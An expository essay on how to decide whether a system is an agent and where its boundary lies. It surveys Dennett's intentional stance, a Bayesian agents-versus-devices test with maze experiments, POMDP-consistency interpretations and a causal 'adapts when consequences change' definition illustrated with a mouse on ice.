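# Predictive and causal criteria for where an agent begins and ends

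## What is being asked, and the concepts needed to answer it

An agent is, roughly, a system that can steer outcomes toward a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the word's use across biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems this way, and few people would dispute it. A person is an agent and a stone is not, but there is no agreed test for whether bacteria, ant colonies, firms, autopilots or language models are agents.

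The problem is difficult partly because people treat three separate questions as one. Is the system an agent at all? Which parts of the world belong to it rather than to its surroundings? At what scale should we describe it: as molecules, as working parts, or as a whole with a few broad states?

### A thermostat, its heater and the room

A thermostat with its dial set to 20 °C controls a heater that warms a room. The thermostat switches the heater on when the air cools to 19 °C and off when the air warms to 21 °C. Between those temperatures, it leaves the heater on or off, as it was.

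Researchers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, credited it with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and the goal of making the room OK. He did so partly as a provocation, and conceded that one can understand a thermostat without ascribing these beliefs to it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) concludes that a thermostat does not meet its minimum conditions for an agent, because the device compares the temperature with a setpoint but has nothing to weigh and no choice about when to act. *A Matter of Time* (2026) gives a reason for a strict criterion. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour, and all would be agents if it were enough that an observer can name a preferred state. *Formalising the intentional stance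 1* (2024) works out mathematically what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and stays neutral on whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions.

None of this settles where the system under discussion ends. "The thermostat" could mean the box on the wall, the box and the heater, or the whole loop, including the air that carries heat back to the sensor. Even under a single account of agency, this choice can change whether the system counts as an agent, as an example from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it would adapt to this sort of change, so the box alone doesn't qualify. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they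 would have built a different thermostat, so the box together with the process that created it does qualify.

A definition of agency can easily leave the boundary between agent and environment unspecified. In 2020 Alex Flint defined an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. A thermostat, heater and room together fit this definition well enough, but Kenton and colleagues point out that it remains unclear which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) defines an agent as a distinguished entity inside a strictly larger system, so we need to identify candidate entities before asking which of them perceive, act and pursue goals.

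The boundary is even harder to draw for software, which has no casing to suggest an answer. Abel and colleagues mention a learning program that uses a neural network to process its observations. One could draw the boundary around the entire network and the random-number generator that feeds it, or around only the last few layers. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) suggests that all such boundaries are conceptual, and that people draw them around relatively connected and stable parts to help describe what is going on.

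That help can be practical. McCarthy's house had one thermostat upstairs, one downstairs, and a third that controlled the hot water at the furnace. When the upstairs got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Both were right, and the problem was a stuck valve. Someone who treated the whole house as one agent could have said only that it was failing at its goal. Treating each thermostat as a separate agent gave a plumber specific parts to check, including the valve.

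Scale is a separate matter, because even with the boundary fixed at the box on the wall, one can describe the box as a vast number of atoms, as a metal strip that bends with the temperature and closes a contact, or as a switch with two positions. McCarthy's example of such layers was the computer, where the physics of transistors gives rise to logic gates, the gates to machine instructions, and the instructions to programming languages. A programmer can ignore the gates because the higher-level variables fully determine what happens at that level. McCarthy thought this never quite works for people, because beliefs and goals leave some behaviour unpredicted even if the underlying physics is deterministic. The high-level description still has an advantage, even for thermostats, because their mechanisms for measuring temperature differ from model to model while the beliefs he ascribed to them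 stay much the same.

So two people can agree that the box is not an agent but disagree about the best scale for describing it. They can also agree on its boundary and scale but disagree about whether it is an agent.

### Prediction, and the trouble with stones

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) took an influential approach to agency based on prediction. He argued in *True Believers* that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires lets us reliably predict a large amount of its behaviour. The similar proposal behind the predictive criterion is to treat a system as a mind when modelling it as one reliably predicts its responses to changed inputs.

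"Mind" here means a system with something like beliefs and goals, whether or not it has conscious experience. The philosopher Jenann Ismael, in *Why Physics Should Care About the Mind*, also separates her account of the mind from the mind-body problem. She describes the mind as an information-processing system that turns perceptual input into action. McCarthy was more cautious and preferred to ascribe beliefs, goals and abilities one at a time, because the few mental qualities that suit a machine vary from one machine to the next.

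The criterion has an immediate problem, because a falling stone is highly predictable and has no mind. A stone dropped from two metres lands after about 0.64 seconds, and no forecast of human behaviour is nearly as accurate. Requiring the prediction to mention goals doesn't help much, since someone could still say that the stone wants to be as low as possible. Abel and colleagues make this point about a rock on a hillside and about a broken thermostat with its output stuck at 20 °C, which could be described as wanting that output. They connect the point to a result about inferring goals from behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, every course of action is equally good, so an empty "goal" of this kind fits whatever a system does.

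A defender of the criterion therefore has to specify which kind of prediction it needs. The criterion is worded in terms of responses to *changed* inputs, and an input can change in two very different ways. It can vary by itself while someone watches, or someone can intervene to change it.

### Observation and intervention

High swimwear sales in June predict high air conditioner sales in July but do not cause them, because hot weather drives both. If a shop halved the price of its swimsuits, it would sell more swimsuits but no more air conditioners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives the older example of a barometer, whose mercury drops before a storm. A fall in air pressure causes both, so forcing the mercury down would not bring on a storm.

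The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other causal relation intact. In the entry's example of a gas grill, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the gas on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If someone instead sets the flame to low by bypassing the gas, for example with kerosene and a match, the model replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and keeps the other equations. The meat then comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because an intervention on a variable changes its effects and not its causes. Randomised drug trials work on the same principle. A coin flip decides who gets the drug, so education and health insurance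 no longer influence who takes it, as they normally would.

Observation can also miss a real cause. A good thermostat keeps the room near 20 °C all year, though the heater runs for hours a day in January and hardly at all in May. Someone comparing only the monthly records would find almost no relation between heating and room temperature, and might conclude that the heater does nothing. Keeping the heater off for one January evening would reveal its effect, because the room would cool.

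### Measuring information

Several views of agency depend on measuring, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) describes one bit as the information gained by ruling out half of the probability. A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes, so seeing it land gives one bit, and seeing three flips gives three. A coin with heads on both sides gives none, as *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) notes, because the outcome is already certain.

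Entropy is the average information gained on learning an outcome or, which comes to the same thing, the uncertainty beforehand. If X is the variable and p(x) the probability of outcome x, then

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

This is 1 bit for the fair coin. It is about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, since one can usually guess the result.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

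I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin and reports the result. A friend who always reports correctly supplies the full bit, and one who guesses without looking supplies nothing. If the friend misreads the coin one time in ten, then on hearing "heads" the listener can be 90 per cent sure of heads. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the report carried about 0.53.

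Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin carries as much information about the report as the report does about the coin. It also doesn't imply causation, since swimwear sales share information with air-conditioner sales although neither causes the other. To measure causal influence, one must set the first variable at random, by intervention, and then compute its mutual information with what follows. Effective information, which matters to the debate about scale, is a measure of this kind.

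The natural way to study a system that changes over time is with a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each next state for each present state. Suppose that in steady weather the heater runs every other minute, and each time it lights, the burner is equally likely to settle at a low or a high flame.

| Now | Next: off | Next: low | Next: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
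| Low | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Coarse-graining means grouping detailed states into fewer, broader ones. In the terms of the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, it maps many microstates onto a single macrostate and from then on treats them identically. Temperature does this to the motions of molecules. Here one can group the low and high flames as "on", which leaves a table of two lines:

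| Now | Next: off | Next: on |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 1 |
| On | 1 | 0 |

In the detailed table, knowing that the heater is off leaves one bit of uncertainty about the next minute. In the coarse table it leaves none, but that table omits the size of the flame.

Grouping "off" with "low" instead works less well, because the forecast for the combined state then depends on which of the two the heater is in. From low it is certain to go off, while from off it has an even chance of jumping to high. Hoel defines the intervention of setting the heater to "on" in the coarse table as an average over setting it to low and setting it to high.

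### Five views

Researchers have used these tools, or argued against relying on them, to defend five views of what agents are and where they end. Dennett holds that a mind is anything we can predict reliably by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. Hoel and his collaborators choose the scale of description by how much causal information it carries. He told Quanta Magazine, in *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), that this is a way of claiming that an agent description is "really real". Others place the edge of an agent at a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. Still others define agents by their internal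 organisation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), for example, argues that behaviour alone is inadequate evidence and that a thermostat only reacts, because nothing inside it can evaluate an alternative.

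## The view that a mind is whatever is best predicted by beliefs and goals

Dennett's answer to the problem of the falling stone starts from three ways people predict things, which he calls stances. He thinks people switch between them depending on which one works and how much effort each takes.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its materials, the forces acting on it, and the laws of physics. A cook who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner is doing a simple version of this. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its makers designed it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method works only while the clock functions as designed. If someone pumps it full of liquid helium, predicting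 what it will do requires the physical stance.

The intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a post on an AI safety research forum, uses a housekeeping robot to compare this stance with two others. An observer can predict the robot from its gears, from its processor, memory and user interface, or from its beliefs and goals.

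The observer must assign the beliefs a system "ought" to have, because an observer free to assign any beliefs could make them fit any behaviour. Dennett's rule is to attribute to the system belief in all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If a pub is showing a football match while some people there discuss AI, jbkjr would expect the football fans to form beliefs about the match and the others about the discussion. For desires, Dennett starts with those nearly everyone has, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the system believes to be a means to them.

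An observer can attribute false beliefs and strange desires to an agent, but each needs a special explanation. For example, a man may falsely believe that there is a snake on the barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one. The observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as the evidence requires.

Dennett says that the strategy of predicting behavior from beliefs and goals works on people almost all the time, and on many other things. Trappers reason about what an animal knows and wants. Growers in places with late spring storms are better off planting apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. Dennett grants that some of these are only useful metaphors,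 but he thinks reliable prediction is the only test that separates real believers from things we merely treat as believers.

### Why a lectern has no beliefs

This view seems to count far too many things as minds, a problem Dennett raises himself. Suppose we say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would correctly predict that it will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to match, so attributing them yields no new predictions.

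The stone fails in much the same way. A goal of being as low as possible would explain why a thrown stone comes down, but not why it follows a parabola instead of some other path to the ground. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point out that it is easier to predict the path directly from Newtonian physics. The stone's supposed goal then adds nothing to the prediction.

The predictive criterion therefore has to compare a goal description with a device description, which maps inputs directly to outputs without mentioning a goal. Attributing a mind to a system is justified only if the goal description predicts more than the device description, or predicts as much and is simpler.

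A chess computer easily meets this criterion. Most positions allow many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen are reasonable. An observer who knows nothing about the computer's circuits can rule out the rest by assuming that it wants to win. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go and contains a neural network that can play at a high level without searching ahead. A device description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, since the device description "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal description "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

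If the comparison depends on what is practical, minds might seem to exist only because observers are limited. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this objection by imagining Martians who could predict everything people do from the motions of particles. The Martians would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to people, so from their point of view people might not be believers.

Dennett replies that such Martians would overlook a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords without seeing that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way.

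He also imagines a contest in which a human and the Martian predict what will happen next. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, checks that the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks the caller to pick up some wine on the way. A human listener predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating a vast number of other things, including that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

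Dennett concludes that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about whether it works are "perfectly objective".

Dennett's view also connects with responses to changed inputs. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) denies that beliefs are idle labels with no causal role, and gives the example of a sign that reads "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window. It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour or lettering would matter much less than changing what passers-by take the sign to mean. One can test these claims by putting up different signs, which is an intervention.

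### What makes a pattern real

*Real Patterns* also gives a more exact account of what it means for a pattern to exist. Dennett printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all of them. It first printed five black bars by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, starting with black. It then added random noise, more to some pictures than to others. The bars are almost perfect in one picture and impossible to see in another.

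Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if each dot is sent separately, but sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions" can take far fewer bits.

The entropy formula gives a rough idea of the savings. If the noise flips one dot in a hundred, specifying the exceptions takes about 73 bits. If it flips a quarter of them, it takes about 730, which is still an improvement. If it flips half, it takes all 900 bits, and by Dennett's definition the bars are no longer there, even though the program started by printing them.

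He uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to get from dots to minds. It is a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and any other cell will be off. This rule is the entire physics of the grid, so anyone who applies it patiently can predict the grid's future perfectly.

Larger patterns nevertheless appear in the grid. A "glider" made of five cells moves diagonally across it, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. One could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of such parts and program it to play chess against itself. An observer who knew this could predict much of what happens next by working out White's best move. Without treating the pattern as a chess player, the observer would have to calculate the states of a few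 trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps.

The short way is riskier, because the program may play badly and stray debris may break the machine. Dennett accepts this, and says predictions from the physical stance are more accurate than those from the design stance, which are more accurate than those from the intentional stance. But the more accurate predictions, he says, usually take too much computation to be practical.

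The chess description may not compress the grid the way "ten black, ten white" compresses a picture. *Real Patterns* treats high-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained behaviour, but *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science undermines this way of justifying them. The chess example shows why one might doubt it. Someone given "ten black, ten white" and a list of exceptions can rebuild the picture exactly, but no one could rebuild trillions of cells from "White will take the rook". The chess description predicts only the few facts about the cells that matter to the game.

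Two people can find different patterns in the same data and both get rich by betting on them. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which of them is right, which matters for the dispute over whether observers discover or choose their descriptions. He still rejects some patterns, such as those of astrology, noting that people have got rich by selling them to others but never by betting on them.

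### Turning the comparison into a calculation

Dennett gave no procedure for deciding when the intentional stance predicts a system best. Orseau and colleagues supplied one based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. They take the system's boundary as given. At each step the system receives an input and returns an output, and an observer records the inputs as a sequence x and the outputs as a sequence y.

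A device, in their sense, is any rule that gives the probability of the next output from the inputs and outputs so far. The observer doesn't know which device the system might be, so the calculation includes a whole set of them. Each device d gets a weight w_d, with the weights adding up to 1, and the probability of the outputs is a weighted average:

M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d d(y|x).

This average, called a mixture, is the probability that the system would have produced the observed outputs if it were a device of some kind.

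The mixture of agents takes more work. A goal u is a function that assigns a reward to what happens. For each goal, the observer calculates which actions would bring the most reward over time. The agent is assumed to take one of these best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the other actions with probability ε, so ε is its rate of error. Since the error rate is unknown too, the calculation averages over all its possible values, and then over the goals:

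M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u π_u(y|x),

where π_u(y|x) is the probability of the observed actions for an agent with goal u.

Finally, the observer starts with a probability of ½ that the system is an agent and ½ that it is a device. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_d(y|x) + M_g(y|x)).

Much depends on the weights. One appealing choice is to include every device that a computer could simulate, and to halve a device's weight for every extra bit in its description. For any goal, these devices include one that combines the goal with a general program for pursuing goals. Its description is longer than the goal alone by a fixed number of bits, so the agent description can never win by more than that amount, however long one watches.

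Orseau and colleagues therefore consider weights that also penalise devices for computing time. The opposite danger is then that everything might start to look like an agent, because the agents in the comparison are not penalised for the time they spend planning. To compensate, the researchers suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. This correction is rather ad hoc, and it could make systems with genuinely complicated goals look less like agents.

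### Balloons in a maze

Their experiments avoid these difficulties by using small sets of devices and goals. A triangle moves up, down, left or right through a maze that contains a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The experimenter chooses its path, and the calculation determines whether the path looks more like the work of an agent or a device.

The devices react only to their own last move and to whether the cell ahead holds a wall, an empty space or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 possible situations, and about 280 trillion fixed rules for responding to them. The device mixture updates its probabilities as the triangle moves. The first time a situation arises, each of the four moves gets a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes left, then left gets 2/5 the next time that situation comes up, and 1/2 the time after that if the triangle goes left again. The agents have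 only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

Each score is a negative log likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a description assigned to the moves actually made, with the minus sign dropped. Lower scores are better, and a gap of g between two scores means odds of e^g to one in favor of the description with the lower score.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
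|---|---|---|---|
| In circles, for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents cannot change goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| At random, for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

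Most of these results are what one would hope for. The odds are nearly 300 million to one that the circling triangle is a device, and about 940 to one that the triangle heading straight for a balloon is an agent. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the path of the triangle that follows the walls, without supposing that it "wants" to avoid them.

The path with a change of goals is more troubling. The triangle seems to head for one balloon but turns towards the green one before reaching it. Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that switch goals, with switches becoming less probable over time. On that assumption, the odds that the triangle is an agent are hundreds of trillions to one. If agents must stick to one goal, the odds for the same path are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. Huge odds in this test can therefore depend as much on which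 agents the observer considers possible as on the system itself.

The random walk reveals a different problem: one description can be strongly favoured over another even when both predict worse than blind guessing. The gap between 141.64 and 144.11 gives a probability of 92 per cent that the triangle is a device. But giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 every time would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is lower, and so better, than the score of either description.

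Adding blind guessing to the comparison as a third possibility could repair this case. With equal starting probabilities, blind guessing would end up with a probability of about 95 per cent. But a description can beat blind guessing without predicting well. The triangle that took a poor route to the blue balloon used 66 steps where 36 would have done, and it counts as an agent at odds of nearly 100,000 to one. Yet few people would call the agent description's predictions reliable, since a score of 72.04 over 66 steps means that it gave the moves actually made an average probability of about 34 per cent (a geometric average), against 25 per cent for guessing.

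The predictive criterion needs an absolute threshold as well as a comparison. A goal description has to predict better than the device description, and well enough to count as predicting "reliably". Bayes' rule doesn't set that threshold. Dennett's is fairly lenient, since he is satisfied with a strategy that usually rules out about ninety per cent of the legal moves in chess and leaves the rest open.

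The test also uses weaker evidence than the criterion calls for, because it scores only one path through one maze. A triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon might be tracking the balloon, or it might be replaying a fixed list of moves that happens to end there. The devices in the experiment don't include such a list, so the triangle would count as an agent either way. Moving the balloon and running the triangle again would distinguish the two cases, but the method doesn't require this. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also objected, in a comment on jbkjr's post, that success in every maze so far would not guarantee success in the next one.

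### Which goals, and how rational?

The most serious objection to the test is that its designers picked the four goals by hand, whereas real systems don't come with a list of candidate goals. If the observer allows every possible goal, some goal will fit any behaviour. For example, the triangle's path would be perfectly rational if its goal were to enter exactly the cells it did enter, in that order. A penalty for complicated goals helps, because the description of such a goal is about as long as a record of the path.

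The penalty does not rule out a trivial goal that values every outcome equally, because such a goal fits any path and takes almost no space to describe. The formula limits the damage by dividing the probability equally among the best moves. With four equally good moves, each gets 1/4, and the trivial goal predicts no better than blind guessing. But it could still distort the result for a system that moves at random. The device mixture has to learn from experience what happens in each of its 24 situations and loses some predictive accuracy each time, whereas the trivial goal requires almost no learning. On a long enough random walk, the calculation would therefore favour treating the system as an agent with the trivial goal.

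Another objection is that an agent can pursue a goal without pursuing it optimally. An average chess player who faces a grandmaster is clearly trying to win, even though he will lose. The error rate ε is meant to cover such cases, but it treats mistakes as random departures from the best move, and human mistakes aren't random. A weak player repeats the same kinds of mistake, often because he has failed to see something, and an observer who knows what he has missed can predict them.

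Dennett's intentional stance depends on predicting a system's behavior from what it believes, even when those beliefs are false. The general theory of Orseau and colleagues allows for an agent with an imperfect model of its surroundings. In the maze, however, they calculate the best moves from the real layout, so their agents can make wrong moves but not because they have false beliefs about the maze.

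The devices also probably don't represent the physical stance, which is their intended role in the paper. "Turn right at a wall" is much closer to a description of how a system was built to work, which is the design stance, than to a law of physics. The experiments therefore compare two high-level descriptions and don't show how well either would predict behavior compared with physics.

### Consistency instead of prediction

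One response is to stop comparing how well different descriptions predict a system. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask instead whether a system's internal states can be read as beliefs, and its outputs as rational choices, without contradiction. They assume that the observer already knows how the system works inside, which they admit is a strong assumption.

A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the true state of the world. It specifies the possible hidden states, the available actions, the rewards, and how likely each action is to lead to each new hidden state and each sensory signal. A rational decision-maker assigns probabilities to the hidden states, updates them by Bayes' rule after every signal, and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

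Interpreting a machine as doing this requires an interpretation map, which assigns to each internal state a set of probabilities for the hidden states. Under this map, whenever the machine receives an input, its new internal state must correspond to exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. Its output must also always be the best action for the beliefs that the map assigns to its current state. Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with the decision problem an agent.

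One worked example is based on a problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. The world has two hidden states, and under the map, m represents the probability that it is in state 1. The machine produces output 1 if m is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise, which is Sondik's solution.

Suppose that m is 0, so that the machine is "certain" that the world is in hidden state 2. It produces output 1. According to the decision problem, this action moves the world from state 2 to state 1 half the time and leaves it in state 2 the other half. The next signal will be a 1 with probability 1/5 if the world is now in state 1, and with probability 3/5 if it is in state 2. If the signal is a 1, Bayes' rule therefore gives hidden state 1 a probability of

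(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4.

The machine computes its next number with a formula that doesn't refer to hidden states. For this input, the formula is 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2. When m is 0, this gives 0.25, as the interpretation requires. If the signal is 2 instead, the machine's formula and the interpretation both give 2/3.

The test does not require the hidden states to exist. Biehl and Virgo stress that a machine's beliefs can be consistent and wrong, because the interpretation has to fit only the machine, not its surroundings. This partly answers the objection about optimality, since a system can fail because it is misinformed and still count as rational, which the agents in the maze could not. But the system must update its beliefs exactly and always choose the best action given those beliefs, so the approach does not cover agents that reason only approximately.

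*Formalising the intentional stance 1* and its companion apply the idea of consistency to behaviour alone. They assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, not just how it responded to one. This is much closer to the evidence the predictive criterion requires. A goal is an event the system is trying to bring about at least once, and the observer may attribute any combination of goal and believed environment for which the system's behaviour is optimal.

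This leads to an odd result about beliefs. A system might have a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, and if it fails, it enters environment Y, but it can't tell the two apart. Action A would then give it a second success in X, while action B would give it a first success in Y. The system should choose B even though it is probably in X, because in X it has already succeeded once, and one success was all it wanted.

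An observer can describe this choice in two ways. The system may be convinced that it is in Y, because it has updated its beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded. Or it may believe, correctly, that it is probably in X, and not care about a second success. Its behaviour is the same in either case, so no behavioural experiment could show which description is right.

### Too many goals fit

Almost every system passes a test that asks only whether its behaviour is consistent with some set of beliefs and goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that for any deterministic behaviour there is a goal and a believed environment that make it the one best way to behave. They do this by supposing the system believes that it will lose all chance of success if it ever acts differently from how it in fact acts. Beliefs of this kind can be attributed even to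 Dennett's lectern or a falling stone.

They also prove the converse, that only deterministic behaviour can be uniquely best in this way. A system that acts at random is in effect choosing by lottery among several deterministic ways of behaving. Its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well. A random system can still be optimal, for example if every action is equally good, so it too has a permissible interpretation, though a trivial one.

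*Formalising the intentional stance 1* describes the result as a no-go theorem of sorts for identifying agents by their behaviour, and mentions the test of Orseau and colleagues as an approach that would have to overcome it. That test gave informative answers in the maze because it considered only four goals. Its answers would have been uninformative if it had allowed every possible goal without a penalty.

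The consistency approach answers the objection about hand-picked goals, since the observer no longer has to choose a list, but no system fails its test. It also still permits trivial goals and sets no standard for reliable prediction. The paper concedes that its approach does not capture Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others, and that it cannot rank the attributions it permits. Consistency can rule out a particular attribution of beliefs and goals, such as one in which the beliefs violate Bayes' rule. Showing that any of the remaining attributions is useful still requires comparing how well they predict and how much effort they take.

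McGregor and colleagues suspect that the missing ranking may come from limits on what a system can remember or compute. They discuss a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, in which a road has two identical exits, only the second leads home, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best plan is to toss a coin at each exit, which gets him home a quarter of the time. The goal of getting home therefore makes coin-tossing the only best plan for this driver, which no goal could do for a driver with a normal memory.

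## The view that an agent is what adapts when the effects of its actions change

Moving the balloons and running the maze again would show whether the triangle was tracking a balloon or replaying a list of moves. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on this kind of experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

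Their example of something that isn't an agent is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by the result, the rock is perfect for stopping water. But if the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and the water would have run past it. By contrast, if a firm sets its price to maximise profit and learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, it will probably charge something else. The firm chose its price partly because of how price affects sales, but the rock isn't that size because it blocks water.

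This criterion is stricter than requiring a system to react to its inputs. A doorbell reacts by following a fixed rule. It rings whenever someone presses the button, and would keep doing so even if the sound began to drive visitors away. To count as adapting, a system must change its rule for turning inputs into outputs because those outputs have begun to have different effects.

The definition also avoids two weaknesses that Kenton and colleagues see in the Bayesian comparison of agents with devices. That comparison scores only what a system actually does, so it may classify the lucky rock as an agent. It also can barely distinguish agents from devices when a system makes a single two-way choice, because mentioning a goal can't make a description as short as "go right" any shorter. The definition can still identify an agent in that case, because even a policy that simple can change when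 its consequences do.

### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

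pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

since it may also slip to the left on an occasion when the cheese is there. Going left succeeds the other 30 per cent of the time. Changing the ice or the cheese can reverse this.

| Chance of not slipping (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
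| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

An ordinary causal graph of this situation has three variables. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. A mechanised causal graph adds a mechanism variable for each of these, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is how slippery the floor is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side.

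Picking the mouse up and putting it in the left-hand square changes its position once without changing any mechanism, whereas resurfacing the floor changes a mechanism. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference by imagining a long series of trials in which the mouse can learn only from earlier trials. An intervention on a mechanism lasts for the whole series, so the mouse can respond to it. An intervention on an ordinary variable affects one trial after the learning has finished, too late for the mouse to adjust.

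To find the graph's arrows, an experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, sets one of the two to different values, and checks whether the other changes. If the mouse starts going left once the cheese is mostly on the left, there is an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy. If it also changes direction when the floor becomes slippery enough, there is an arrow from the ice to the policy. Both arrows run from the consequences of the mouse's choice to its rule for choosing. If the mouse always went right, the graph would have neither arrow.

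### Separating goals from means

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it presumably cares about the ice only because of the cheese. The experimenter can show this by handing out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse is standing. The mouse's position then no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so it has no reason to adapt to the ice, and the arrow from the ice disappears. The arrow from the cheese remains because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to cut off in this way.

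We can also check the reverse case, in which the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up. Its policy should then stop responding to the cheese. If the policy still responds, it is changing for some reason other than its consequences.

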